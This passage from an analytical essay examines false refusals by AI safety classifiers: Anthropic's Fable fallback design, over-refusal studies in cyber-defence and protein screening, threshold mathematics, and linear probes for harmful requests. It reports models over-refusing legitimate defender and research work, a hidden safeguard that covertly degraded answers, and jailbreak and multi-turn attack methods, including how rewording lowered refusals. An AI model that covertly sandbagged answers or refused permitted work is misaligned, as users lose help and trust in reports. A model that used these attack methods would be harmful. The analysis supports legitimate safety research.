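Anthropic then tested whether its older models and some from other companies could produce the same exploit demonstration. All of them could, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

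The cost rule alone wouldn't justify this change, because H is close to zero if an attacker can get the same code from Haiku 4.5. Blocking could still have been sensible if the realistic alternative was a longer suspension, which would have left every user without the model.

In August Anthropic moved the boundary the other way for biology. It rewrote the list of permitted and forbidden content behind the classifier, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask about lab results, symptoms and ordinary coursework. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the company still considered Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), which covered Fable 5.1 in September,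 also reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, though this may be the August change rather than a second one.

An 85% reduction in biology fallbacks means that most of the earlier ones were on requests Anthropic now considers acceptable. It doesn't show whether more harmful requests are now missed, which depends on how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a more lenient threshold. Anthropic describes the new classifier as better at fine distinctions and checked that it still generally flags harmful and dual-use research content. But it doesn't report how often harmful requests were missed before or after the change, so that rate could have changed considerably even if the classifier still "generally" flags such content.

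### Harmless requests that look like attacks

False refusals also affect people doing cyber-defence. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, analysed 2,390 requests that student teams made to language models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States. The students defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. These refusals were false, though they came from language models trained for safety rather than from separate classifiers.

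The models refused 12.2% of the requests outright, and Campbell found large differences between tasks:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The wording of a request mattered most. Requests with words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", which are rarely needed for log analysis, were 2.72 times as likely to be refused.

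Students who stated their authorisation got less help from the models, though Campbell had expected them to get more. When his team rewrote prompts to remove phrases such as "I'm on the blue team", the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. (He calls these "refused prompts", but their refusal rate before rewriting was only 21.8%, so presumably the models' answers vary between attempts.) He suggests that the models treat a claim of authorisation as confirmation that the task is dangerous. That inference would be reasonable if such claims were more common in attacks than in honest requests, as they may well be in the jailbreaks used for safety training, but it was always wrong in this competition.

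Campbell also argues that refusals weaken only the defenders, because attackers face no equivalent constraint. This is convincing for routine tasks, which many models can do, but less so for a skill that only the newest models have, since an attacker may have nowhere else to get it. The data also contain no attackers, so a model that helped everybody with everything would have scored perfectly.

Two common over-refusal benchmarks, XSTest and OKTest, test the effect of wording directly, using harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as where to shoot a good photo. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, used them to study training data. Safety examples usually pair a harmful request with a stock apology and a reason for refusing. Kim and Kim trained one copy of the small model Llama-3.1-8B on such examples and another on examples that gave only the reason. The first copy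 answered 39% of the harmless questions in XSTest and 41% of those in OKTest, while the second answered 71% and 60%.

They describe safety as comparable, which is roughly fair. The model complied with 2% of the harmful requests in one test set either way, but its compliance rose from 2% to 6% in another. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model becoming more permissive.

These benchmarks help find models that react to single words, but a model that handles "shoot a photo" correctly may still refuse a virologist's legitimate question.

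### Strictness without discernment

A model that refuses often can seem to have good judgement if it refuses dangerous material more often than harmless material. In *BioFirewall*, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked three Claude models to screen 844 protein sequences, of which 482 were toxins used as safe stand-ins for more dangerous agents and 362 were harmless. The models could allow, flag or refuse a sequence, but two of them often declined to judge.

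| Model | Toxins it declined to judge | Harmless sequences it declined to judge | Toxins stopped, counting declined ones | Harmless sequences stopped, counting declined ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 83.2% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.3% | 6.6% | 83.0% | 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |

If a declined sequence counts as stopped, Sonnet stopped 401 toxins and Opus stopped 400. But Sonnet also stopped 136 harmless sequences, while Opus stopped 29.

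Both models declined toxins more often than harmless sequences, so their refusals carry some information. But Mahaboob Ali and colleagues warn that a refusal is a policy response that correlates with hazard, and doesn't establish that the model screened the sequence. When the models gave a verdict on a toxin, Sonnet recognised 2 of 83 and Opus recognised 32 of 114. A small classifier built for protein sequences did far better, catching 98.8% of the toxins with its threshold set to stop 8.0% of the harmless sequences, the same share that Opus stopped.

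The number of false refusals also depends on how the term is defined. The prompt asked for a safety check, which is a legitimate request even when the sequence is a toxin. For a biosecurity officer trying to find dangerous sequences, all 399 toxins that Sonnet declined to judge could count as false refusals. The comparison is further limited because the three models come from one company and the researchers called each model once per sequence, though a model may answer differently next time.

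### What fallback does to the threshold

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and reduce the harm its false positives do to users. With fallback, a flagged request goes to a less capable model, so a user with a harmless request loses only the difference in quality between the two models' answers. Anthropic calls this a far better experience than an outright refusal.

The earlier decision rule compared two options, and falling back to a weaker model adds a third. Let F′ be what a harmless user loses by getting the weaker model's answer, and H′ the damage if the weaker model answers a harmful request. As before, p is the probability that the request is harmful.

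| Response | Cost if the request is harmless | Cost if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Full model answers | 0 | H |
| Weaker model answers | F′ | H′ |
| Outright refusal | F | 0 |

Letting the full model answer costs pH on average, and falling back costs (1 − p)F′ + pH′. Falling back is cheaper when

p > F′ / (F′ + H − H′).

For outright refusal, the threshold was F / (F + H). Suppose again that a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, that getting the weaker model's answer is only a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal (F′ = 0.1F), and that a harmful user can do only 1% as much damage with the weaker model (H′ = 10F). The threshold then falls from about 0.1% to about 0.01%. The developer should intervene on requests that are a tenth as likely to be harmful, because each mistaken intervention does a tenth as much harm.

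A similar comparison shows when to refuse outright instead of falling back:

p > (F − F′) / (F − F′ + H′).

With the same numbers, this is about 8%. So the full model should answer requests below 0.01%, the weaker model should answer those between 0.01% and 8%, and the system should refuse the rest. Fable's design is similar, since Opus has its own safety systems and can refuse requests that fall back to it.

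Fallback justifies a stricter threshold than refusal only if

F′/F < (H − H′)/H.

Fallback justifies a stricter threshold than outright refusal only if the share of the loss that the harmless user still bears is smaller than the share of the harm that fallback prevents. For "What is protein?", the remaining loss F′ is practically zero, because any recent model can answer it. For a drug designer who chose Fable because older models can't do the work, F′ may be close to F, the loss from an outright refusal. If the drug designer still bears 80% of the loss and the weaker model could do 30% of the harm, fallback prevents only 70% of the harm, so it calls for a more lenient threshold than outright refusal would. The false refusals that sounded most ridiculous in June were therefore among those that hurt users least, while those in specialist work hurt more because the weaker model wasn't good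 enough.

In the Amazon case, H′ equals H. Opus 4.8 was among the models that could produce the exploit demonstration, so sending that request from Fable to Opus prevented nothing unless Opus's own safeguards stopped it. When H′ equals H, the formula's threshold is 1, so falling back is never worthwhile.

H′ also changes as developers upgrade the fallback model. Fable's biology fallback was first Opus 4.8 and is now the more capable Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable at the long research tasks that worry the company most. Opus 5.5 is closer to Fable in this respect, so it has its own biology classifiers and falls back to Opus 5. A stronger fallback model helps harmless users but may also help malicious ones.

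False refusals also cause practical problems that the formula leaves out. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a flagged conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may set off the same classifier again, because the flagged message is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, web results and the model's memory of the user, so text the user never wrote can cause a switch.

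Programs that call the model directly don't get fallback unless their developers set it up. In the anonymous exam test, each block came back as an error, which according to the page could halt a larger task involving several agents. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured, because Anthropic's programming tool recorded a switch between models in a separate log entry and not in the answer.

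### Notices, appeals and verified access

A visible notice lets the user respond to a false refusal, though it doesn't prevent one. Fable initially had one safeguard without a notice. When a request seemed to be about developing frontier language models, Fable still answered, but its answer was deliberately less effective. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

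Even AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic joined the criticism. A user could rely on a weakened answer without ever knowing that a better one existed. Researchers who test models worried that they could no longer trust their measurements. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hampering everyone else's, which would concentrate power. Telling users that an answer has been weakened addresses the complaint about secrecy, but not Howard's objection.

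Anthropic's first defence was that rivals already broke its terms of service by using Claude to build competing models, and that those most willing to do so should get no help. It also gave a technical reason for secrecy, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Attackers can probe a visible safeguard to find its boundary, so it has to be more robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and make very few false refusals. Within days of the launch, the company apologised and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, warning that users might see more false refusals. Notifying users can thus make each error less harmful but errors more frequent. Counting only errors makes secrecy look better than it is, because a user who relies on a bad answer may lose more than one who is told to look elsewhere.

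Appeals mostly help later users. Anthropic asks people to report wrong blocks and uses the reports to narrow its classifiers, but a report doesn't get the original question answered. If someone had to review a request before releasing the answer, the harm from a false refusal would depend on how long the review took. A delay might be acceptable for a research project but make the answer useless to a student team whose server is under attack. Reports come only from people who bother to complain, so they are a poor basis for estimating the false-refusal rate.

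False refusals can also cost users money. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for a request blocked before any output if a biology, distillation or language-model-development classifier blocked it, but not if a cybersecurity classifier did. It charges for these blocks to disrupt coordinated attacks. The company explains the difference by saying that false refusals are rarest in the categories it charges for, which implies that its cybersecurity classifiers still make more of them. A biologist whom the classifier wrongly blocks may now pay for both the refusal and the weaker model's answer.

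Verified access instead changes the evidence about the request. Suppose a virology question has a 1% chance of being harmful when an anonymous user asks it, so the odds are 1 to 99. If verified status is 100 times as common among honest people who ask this question as among malicious ones, the odds for a verified user are 1 to 9,900, or about 0.01%. With H = 1,000F and outright refusal, the threshold is 0.1%, so the developer can answer the question without changing it. Typing "I'm authorised" can't have this effect, because anyone can type it. Campbell therefore recommends that authorisation be a signal from the system and not just text in the prompt.

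Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for research organisations. For Opus 5 and 5.5, it also considers "account trust signals", but doesn't list them. An independent researcher or a student may not belong to an organisation that qualifies for verification, and as of the help page's latest version, the cyber programme doesn't include Opus 5.5. Malicious employees and people who steal verified accounts can also use the credential. And if H were a million times F, the threshold would be about 0.0001%, so a verified user's question at 0.01% would still be far too risky to answer. For the worst harms, verification would have to provide much stronger evidence, or the developer would have to keep some blocks for verified users too.

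A system can also give part of an answer. The one that Mahaboob Ali and colleagues built can return general context without operational detail, and it checks the text for things like DNA sequences and laboratory steps before releasing it. They cite evidence that legitimate users fare better with such graded responses than with a flat refusal. A partial answer is another kind of fallback, and like the others it has to be more useful to the honest user than to the attacker.

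### What an acceptable rate could mean

The average false-refusal rate is easy to measure, but capping it still allows a classifier to refuse people in one profession every time. To prevent this, a developer could set a limit per user, for example that no more than 1 user in 1,000 loses over a tenth of their sessions to false refusals. This would detect concentrated refusals even if nobody had thought to check a particular profession. It would also require tracking refusals by account, and an account with frequent refusals may belong to a badly served biologist or a persistent attacker.

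A separate limit for each profession is more direct. It requires enough independent harmless requests from each profession, just as a bound on missed harm requires enough harmful examples. Counting requests can be misleading when they aren't independent. A screening system built by Mahaboob Ali and colleagues refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, which gives an upper bound of 1.03% on its false-refusal rate at 95% confidence. But 280 of the plans were the same template with a different gene name, and the whole set came from three templates. Treating the set as three independent examples raises the bound to 63%.

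Holding all professions to the same false-refusal rate would also require a more lenient threshold in virology, where a missed harm could be worst. This is because harmless requests from virologists resemble dangerous ones far more than those from accountants do. Verified access can avoid this problem for the virologists it covers.

The other approach is to compare false refusals with the harm they avert. Suppose that 5% of a million sessions involve an unnecessary fallback, each a loss of 0.1F, for a total of 5,000F. If each harm prevented is worth 990F, as in the earlier example, the safeguards have to prevent about five harms per million sessions to make up for that loss. If each is worth a million F, preventing one harm per 200 million sessions is enough. Almost any rate of false refusals passes this test when H is large enough, so the test needs to be applied to the last widening of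 the margin separately, as well as to the safeguards as a whole.

Suppose a narrow margin affects 1% of sessions and prevents nine harms per million, and a wide one affects 5% and prevents ten. If each harm counts as 990F, the wide margin is worthwhile overall, since it prevents 9,900F of harm and causes 5,000F of losses. But moving from the narrow margin to the wide one adds 4,000F of losses and prevents only 990F more harm, so the narrow margin is better. Anthropic has published the share of sessions affected and the fall in biology fallbacks, but not how many harms either version of the classifier prevented, so outsiders can't do this calculation for Fable.

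They would also need a realistic F. Falsely refusing "What is protein?" is a minor annoyance, but other false refusals could do serious harm. Anthropic believes that AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine. If it is right, a block that delays a useful drug by a month could lead to deaths, and F would be comparable to some of the harms the classifier exists to prevent. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 between H and F, chosen with annoyed users in mind, would then be wrong for the subject where Anthropic set its widest margin.

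## When the safe requests do not form a simple region

Anthropic at first blocked almost all of biology because it had no classifier that could tell dangerous work from similar-looking legitimate work. A developer who wants a proven guarantee against missed harm can end up refusing almost everything even when a simple boundary would perfectly separate safe requests from harmful ones. This happens because the closure algorithm keeps false refusals low only if nearly all the truly safe requests belong to every candidate safe set that fits the examples, and for many ordinary shapes of the safe set they don't.

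### A box around the harmful requests

Suppose the harmful requests fill a box and everything outside it is safe. A developer could draw the smallest box around the known harmful examples and refuse whatever falls inside. This is the closure algorithm with the classes swapped. The learned box lies inside the true one, so the classifier never refuses a safe request, but it lets through every harmful request between the two boxes, which is the error the developer most needs to prevent.

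A classifier that must never allow a harmful request has to refuse every request that could be in the harmful box. Suppose the sheet of paper with axes for dangerous chemicals and practical steps has a harmful example at (0.8, 0.8) and a safe one at (0.6, 0.6). The classifier can allow a request at (0.5, 0.5), because any box containing both that request and the harmful example would also contain the safe one. But it has to refuse requests at (0.5, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.5). A wide, flat harmful box above the safe example could contain the first, and a tall, narrow one to its right could contain the second. At most one of these requests is harmful, since any box containing both would also contain the safe example, but the classifier has to refuse both because either could be harmful.

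There is no largest harmful box that fits the examples, so there is no smallest safe set. The complement of a box does not meet the condition that Sharma and Sun cite for learning without missed harm.

Each safe example clears only the requests that are farther than it is from the harmful one on every axis, and such requests are rare when there are many axes. Suppose the harmful requests sit close together in one corner of a cube, and the harmless ones spread evenly over the rest. On each axis, a safe example has a 1/2 chance of being nearer to that corner than a new harmless request is, so it clears the request with probability 1/2^d, where d is the number of axes. With d = 100, the classifier needs at least 2^99 safe examples, about 6 × 10^29, to clear half of the harmless requests. If the safe set were a box, about 33,000 examples would keep false refusals below 5%.

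The choice of side can also affect computing time. Kanade and Thaler, who allow for wrong labels, study classes built from yes-or-no features. If a request is safe whenever it has at least one of several reassuring features, a simple algorithm finds a suitable classifier in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features. For example, a developer can remove from the list any feature that has appeared in a harmful request. If safety depends on combinations of features, the time their algorithms need grows roughly exponentially with the square root of the number of features.

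### A harmful pocket among safe requests

The closure algorithm can fail even when the safe set is made of very simple pieces. Suppose each request is a single number, and the safe examples are at 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. If the safe set is one interval, the classifier can allow everything from 0.1 to 0.7. If the safe set could be either one interval or two, a harmful gap might lie between any two neighbouring examples, however close they are. For a new request at 0.35, one candidate safe set runs from 0.1 to just below 0.35 and from just above 0.35 to 0.7. This candidate contains every example but excludes the new request, so the classifier must refuse the request. The same is true of every other new request, however many safe examples there are.

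The usual measure of a class's size is its VC dimension, which is 4 here, so a learner that is allowed a few mistakes needs only a modest number of examples.

If somebody finds just one harmful request, at 0.55, the only gap must lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and the classifier can allow everything from 0.1 to 0.4. But this works only because the developer knows that there is at most one gap. If there could be two, the second might be anywhere, and the classifier would go back to refusing every new request. A developer who allows for one more gap than exists will never find a harmful example in the extra one, so the classifier will keep refusing every new request.

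Sharma and Sun give an extreme version, in which the safe set runs from 1/4 to 3/4 except for a single point b. If the examples are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the chance that any of them lands exactly on b is zero, so no amount of data reveals where it is. In their setting, rejected applicants can move up to 1/2 to a point the classifier accepts. A classifier that puts the gap in the wrong place accepts b, and in the worst case a quarter of all applicants move there. An unsafe point that never appears in ordinary data can cause many errors once people have a reason to look for it.

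The classifier becomes useful again if it is required to allow harmful requests only rarely, rather than never. It can then allow the whole range between the lowest and highest safe examples, provided that reviewers have found nothing harmful inside it. If they have checked 3 million random requests, the developer can be 95% confident that harmful requests in that range make up less than about one in a million of all traffic.

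Like the definition used by Kanade and Thaler, the bound measures missed harm as a share of all requests. If one request in a million lies in the pocket, the classifier can let all of those requests through without violating the bound. A service with 100 million requests a day would then miss 100 harmful requests daily.

### Flat boundaries learned from safe examples alone

A linear probe draws a flat boundary, so its natural concept class is all half-spaces, the regions on one side of such a boundary. If the developer has only safe examples, the conservative classifier allows exactly their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Any half-space that contains all the examples also contains their hull. A point outside the hull might be harmful, because a flat boundary can separate it from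 all the examples.

The false-refusal rate depends on how many harmless requests are corners of their own hull. Take m + 1 harmless requests in random order, and let the classifier learn from all but the last. It refuses the last one only if that request is a corner of the hull of all m + 1. Each request is equally likely to come last, so

average false-refusal rate = average number of corners / (m + 1).

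In two dimensions, 1,000 normally distributed requests span a region with about a dozen corners, so the classifier falsely refuses little more than 1% of harmless requests. In many dimensions, nearly every request is a corner, so the classifier falsely refuses nearly all harmless requests.

A short geometric argument shows how bad this gets. Suppose harmless requests are equally likely to lie anywhere in a d-dimensional ball.

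- For each safe example, draw a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre of the large ball to the example.
- Take any point p in the hull. At least one example must lie at least as far out as p in the direction from the centre to p. Seen from p, that example and the centre are then at least 90 degrees apart, which means that p lies in the small ball between them.
- The small balls therefore cover the whole hull. Each has at most half the radius of the large ball, and so at most 1/2^d of its volume.

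With N examples, the hull fills at most N/2^d of the ball's volume, so at least half of new harmless requests fall outside it until N exceeds 2^(d − 1).

| Numbers per request | Safe examples that suffice for 5% false refusals, if the safe set is a box | Minimum for 50% false refusals, for half-spaces and requests spread evenly over a ball |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 2,400 | 512 |
| 30 | about 8,500 | about 540 million |
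| 100 | about 33,000 | about 6 × 10^29 |

The last column is only a lower limit. *Computing the Volume is Difficult* has a stronger result for samples whose size is a fixed power of the dimension, N = d^a. For large enough d, even the best-placed N points span less than a share

(2ae · ln d / d)^(d/2)

of the ball, where e is about 2.718. A developer who could choose the examples freely would therefore do little better than one who took them at random.

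A much smaller figure, 2^(d/2)/d, or about 10^13 for d = 100, sometimes appears for this problem. With that many examples, however, at most about one new request in 10^17 would fall inside the hull, by the argument above. The figure is closer to the number of examples needed before any of them falls inside the hull of the others.

The number of examples needed depends heavily on how they are spread. In *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*, Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid took random corners of a cube as their points. When d is large, the hull fills almost the whole cube if the number of points is somewhat above 1.213^d, and almost none of it if the number is somewhat below. For d = 100, this threshold is about 240 million points, which is at least conceivable. But the result applies to the inside of the cube. If new requests also came from the corners, the hull would contain only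 those that exactly matched an earlier example. The examples have to be more extreme than the new requests, so a developer might cover more new requests by writing deliberately unusual harmless examples than by sampling ordinary ones.

### Answering only where every candidate agrees

Harmful examples can help a great deal when the boundary between safe and harmful requests is flat. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied classifiers that may abstain but must never give a wrong answer. Their classifier answers only when all the candidate classifiers that fit the examples agree, as a KWIK learner does.

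El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other rule that is certain never to err can answer more often. A rule that answers a case on which two fitting candidates disagree contradicts one of them, and that one might be correct. So a cleverer algorithm can't reduce false refusals unless the developer gives up certainty or assumes more. They also point out that the usual way to abstain, putting a threshold on a score, doesn't produce this region.

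When the boundary is flat, the classifier can check each request efficiently. It labels the request "harmful", adds it to the examples, and tests whether a flat boundary can still separate the two classes. If one can, the request may be harmful, and the classifier refuses it.

With a finite list of candidates, such a classifier eventually answers almost everything. By El-Yaniv and Wiener's formula, if there are 1,000 candidates, about 14,000 examples are enough to leave at most 5% of cases unanswered, with 95% confidence. A classifier that is allowed to be wrong in 5% of cases needs only about 200. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of candidates for the first classifier, but only with its logarithm for the second. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the proportional growth is unavoidable in general, using an example much like the hidden pocket. Suppose exactly one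 of 1,000 rare topics is harmful. Each harmless request then rules out only the topic it is about.

Half-spaces are an infinite class, and there may be no guarantee for them. In the paper's example, the harmless requests lie on one arc and the harmful ones on another, with the arcs bulging toward each other like back-to-back brackets. The gap between them is about 1.17 units wide at its narrowest, and a vertical line down the middle separates them without error. Yet the conservative classifier refuses every new harmless request, as it did when the harmless requests lay on a circle. This is because each new request falls between two neighbouring harmless examples, where a flat boundary could cut it off and still keep every example on the correct side.

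A developer who knew about the gap could avoid this. Syed and colleagues consider flat boundaries with no requests within a distance δ on either side. The classifier can then safely allow everything within 2δ of the hull. With δ = 0.58, one safe example in the middle of the arc is enough for the classifier to allow the whole arc. But the developer has to know that the gap is empty, and someone who disguises a harmful request may be trying to move it there. In many dimensions, their bound still permits exponentially many false refusals.

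The result is better if requests come from a mixture of bell curves. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that only a small part of the sample then determines which candidates still fit, so the share of unanswered cases shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. For m examples in d dimensions, the size of that part is at most of the order of (ln m)^d. With a million examples, this is about 190 in two dimensions, which makes the bound useful. In ten dimensions it is about 2.5 × 10^11, far more than the whole sample, so the bound is practically useless.

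High dimension alone doesn't make the problem hopeless, though. Suppose requests are equally likely to lie anywhere in a 100-dimensional ball, and the developer knows that the true boundary passes through its centre, so half of them are harmful. Suppose also that the developer has a million labelled examples, which is a lot but far fewer than 6 × 10^29. A standard bound that El-Yaniv and Wiener quote then implies, with 95% confidence, that every boundary that fits the examples disagrees with the true one on at most 0.22% of requests, and so lies within about 0.4 degrees of it. Boundaries that fit the examples can disagree only on requests within that angle of the true boundary, which make up about 5.5% of the ball.

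The disputed region here is about 25 times as large as the largest disagreement between a fitting boundary and the true one. Learning theorists use a measure of this ratio, the disagreement coefficient, to describe how hard such problems are. The coefficient is unbounded for the two arcs because a boundary can cut off any given request while misclassifying almost nothing. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* tightens the limits on the size of the disputed region, typically by at least a logarithmic factor.

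The same geometry determines whether reviewers can save effort by labelling only disputed requests. According to *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), this kind of active learning achieves exponential savings if and only if an error-free classifier quickly learns to answer nearly everything. If reviewing refused requests hardly shrinks the disputed region, the cause may therefore be the shape of the safe region, not just the size of the sample.

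However, the half-ball is an unusually favourable case. If the harmful requests occupy only a small cap at the edge of the ball, a random sample contains few of them. When it contains none, the classifier again allows only the convex hull of the safe examples.

### Getting around the shape

A developer who doubts that the safe set is a single box can let it be a union of several. This makes the class more likely to contain the true safe set, but brings back the problem of hidden harmful pockets. Even with two boxes, a thin harmful strip could run between them and through any given new request.

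One solution is to have people sort the safe examples by topic. The classifier learns the smallest box around each topic's examples and allows any request that falls in at least one box. With 50 topics and ten numbers per request, about 2,400 examples per topic, or 120,000 in total, are enough to keep false refusals in each topic below 5% with 95% confidence for that topic. However, the guarantee then depends on 50 assumptions about shape, one for each topic, and a pocket of harmful requests inside any box would break it.

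Collecting more harmless examples helps only if it makes the candidates that fit the data agree. It doesn't help with the two arcs or the possible gap between intervals. One harmful example from a pocket can help more than any number of safe ones, so reviewers may learn more by looking for unusual harmful requests than by labeling random traffic. But a proof also requires a limit on the number of pockets, and failing to find more pockets doesn't establish that limit.

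A classifier can be guaranteed to answer many more cases if it is allowed a small error rate. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 examples, the bounds of El-Yaniv and Wiener guarantee that a classifier that never errs can answer at least 30% of cases, while one that answers every case errs on at most 1.1%. The two also describe a compromise that answers the undisputed cases and a random share of the others. If it answers half of all cases, at most 0.6% of its answers are wrong.

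Allowing a classifier a few errors can let it answer many more cases. In a toy example from Gangrade and colleagues, each case is a number between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its label is 1. A classifier that must never err can answer almost none of these cases. If it may err on a share ε of all cases, it can answer a share 2√ε. It can therefore answer 2% of cases if it may err on 0.01%, and 20% if it may err on 1%.

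But these errors are again measured as shares of all cases or of all answers, so a guarantee of at most 1.1% provides no protection when harmful requests are rarer than that. A separate limit for each kind of harm would provide some protection, but setting those limits requires harmful examples of every kind, including kinds nobody has thought of.

Better features can give the set of safe requests a simpler shape. On the sheet of paper, the smallest box around a question about gas warfare at (0.9, 0.2) and a bread recipe at (0.2, 0.9) also contained a request for a synthesis route at (0.8, 0.8). Suppose the developer replaces each request's two numbers with the smaller one. Both safe requests then score 0.2 and the harmful one scores 0.8. If a request is dangerous only when both numbers are high enough, the safe set is an interval from zero up to some limit. The closure algorithm allows every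 score up to the highest score among the safe examples, and about 60 safe examples suffice to keep false refusals below 5% with 95% confidence.

The same idea works for several hazards at once. If each hazard has its own score and a request is safe only when all the scores are low, the safe set is a box with one corner at zero. Syed and colleagues used a box of this kind in simulations where their system had to detect when people wanted a different search result. As the number of features rose from 10 to 40, the system lost only 4–6% more clicks than one that was given the true box from the start. The data were artificial, though, and constructed so that a box was the right shape.

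With better features, the guarantee depends on the scores instead of on the shape of the original region. If someone disguises a request for a synthesis route so that it scores only 0.1 for practical steps, the smaller of its two scores is 0.1. The classifier then has to allow it, because any limit low enough to exclude it would also exclude the bread recipe.

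## How harmful requests are arranged inside models

If one number inside a language model were always higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, the safe set would be an interval, which is one of the easiest cases for the closure algorithm. This is plausible because many researchers think models represent concepts as directions in their activation space.

Researchers usually look for such a direction with linear probes, which they typically fit to the activations of labelled requests at one layer and one position in the text. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the harmless requests from that of the harmful ones. Either way, a request's score is how far its activation lies along the resulting direction.

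A perfect fit to the training examples may mean nothing, because when there are no more examples than coordinates, a flat boundary can almost always separate them, even if the labels are random. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, dropped two subjects from a study of scientific abstracts because they had fewer than 4,000 abstracts on each, and some of their models have over 4,000 coordinates per layer.

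### The case for a single direction

Saglam and colleagues also studied safety, using harmful and harmless requests, some direct and some disguised in the style of a jailbreak. Their classifier separated harmful from harmless requests with a ROC-AUC of 0.98. ROC-AUC (AUC for short) is the area under the trade-off curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

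The classifier was a six-layer neural network reading the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Such a network can learn a curved boundary, so this result doesn't show that the boundary is flat, despite the paper's title. All the classifier's errors were on disguised requests.

| Type of request | Number tested | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, harmless | 1,000 | 0 refused |
| Direct, harmful | 1,000 | 0 missed |
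| Disguised, harmless | 210 | 55 refused (26%) |
| Disguised, harmful | 2,000 | 163 missed (8%) |

The AUC doesn't show this because most of the pairs it covers are easy to rank. About 12% of the pairs match a disguised harmful request with a disguised harmless one. If the classifier ranked all the other pairs correctly, its AUC on the disguised pairs would be only 0.84.

In *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025), Shah, Angeline and colleagues give more direct evidence for a single direction. They trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hatred. At all but one layer, a single dominant direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the probes' 55 weight vectors. If the vectors were equally long, they would typically lie within about 13 degrees of that direction. Shifting the model's activations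 along it cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 94% to 50%, so the direction affects what the model does.

But each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones, with the harmless ones taken from a general collection of instructions. If all 55 probes used the same ten harmless prompts, that could make them point the same way for reasons unrelated to harm. Average accuracy was 90% on held-out data, but it fell to 65% when Shah and colleagues tested the probes on a different set of harmful requests and on school maths problems, two groups that should be easy to tell apart. When they ranked words by the weapons probe's score, "the" and "Halifax" came near the top and "terrorism" came tenth.

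They also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were also accurate and had a dominant direction of their own. At least two directions therefore carry information that distinguishes the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, so a classifier that uses only the first misses some of it.

### Attacks, languages and context

The direction that separates harmful from harmless conversations can depend on how someone asks. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied conversations in which an automated attacker pursues a harmful goal over several messages. One attack method escalates gradually, another approaches the subject through a network of fictional characters, and a third writes a plan and carries it out step by step. For each method, they subtracted the average activation in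 harmless conversations from the average in harmful ones.

They compared the resulting directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosines were low to moderate, and the direction for the planning method had little in common with the other two. Yet harmful conversations generally became easier to separate from harmless ones as they went on, and a direction learned from one method worked moderately well on the others. Some of the difference between directions may reflect the style of each attack, since the harmless conversations weren't attacks.

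Two weakly aligned directions can both separate harmful from harmless requests, because a probe doesn't need the best direction to detect a large difference. Suppose harmful and harmless requests form two round clouds with centres five standard deviations apart. A probe along the line between the centres can miss only 1% of harmful requests while refusing 0.4% of harmless ones. Along a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to that line, the centres are only 1.5 standard deviations apart. A probe using that direction still has an AUC of 0.86, but it must refuse about 80% of harmless requests to miss only 1% of harmful ones.

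The harm direction seems more stable across languages than the scores along it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, took a harm direction from ten widely used languages and applied it to others, including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. It still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages. But scores were lower in the languages with the least text online, where the three models tested refused 43.9% of harmful requests, compared with 87.9% in the widely used languages.

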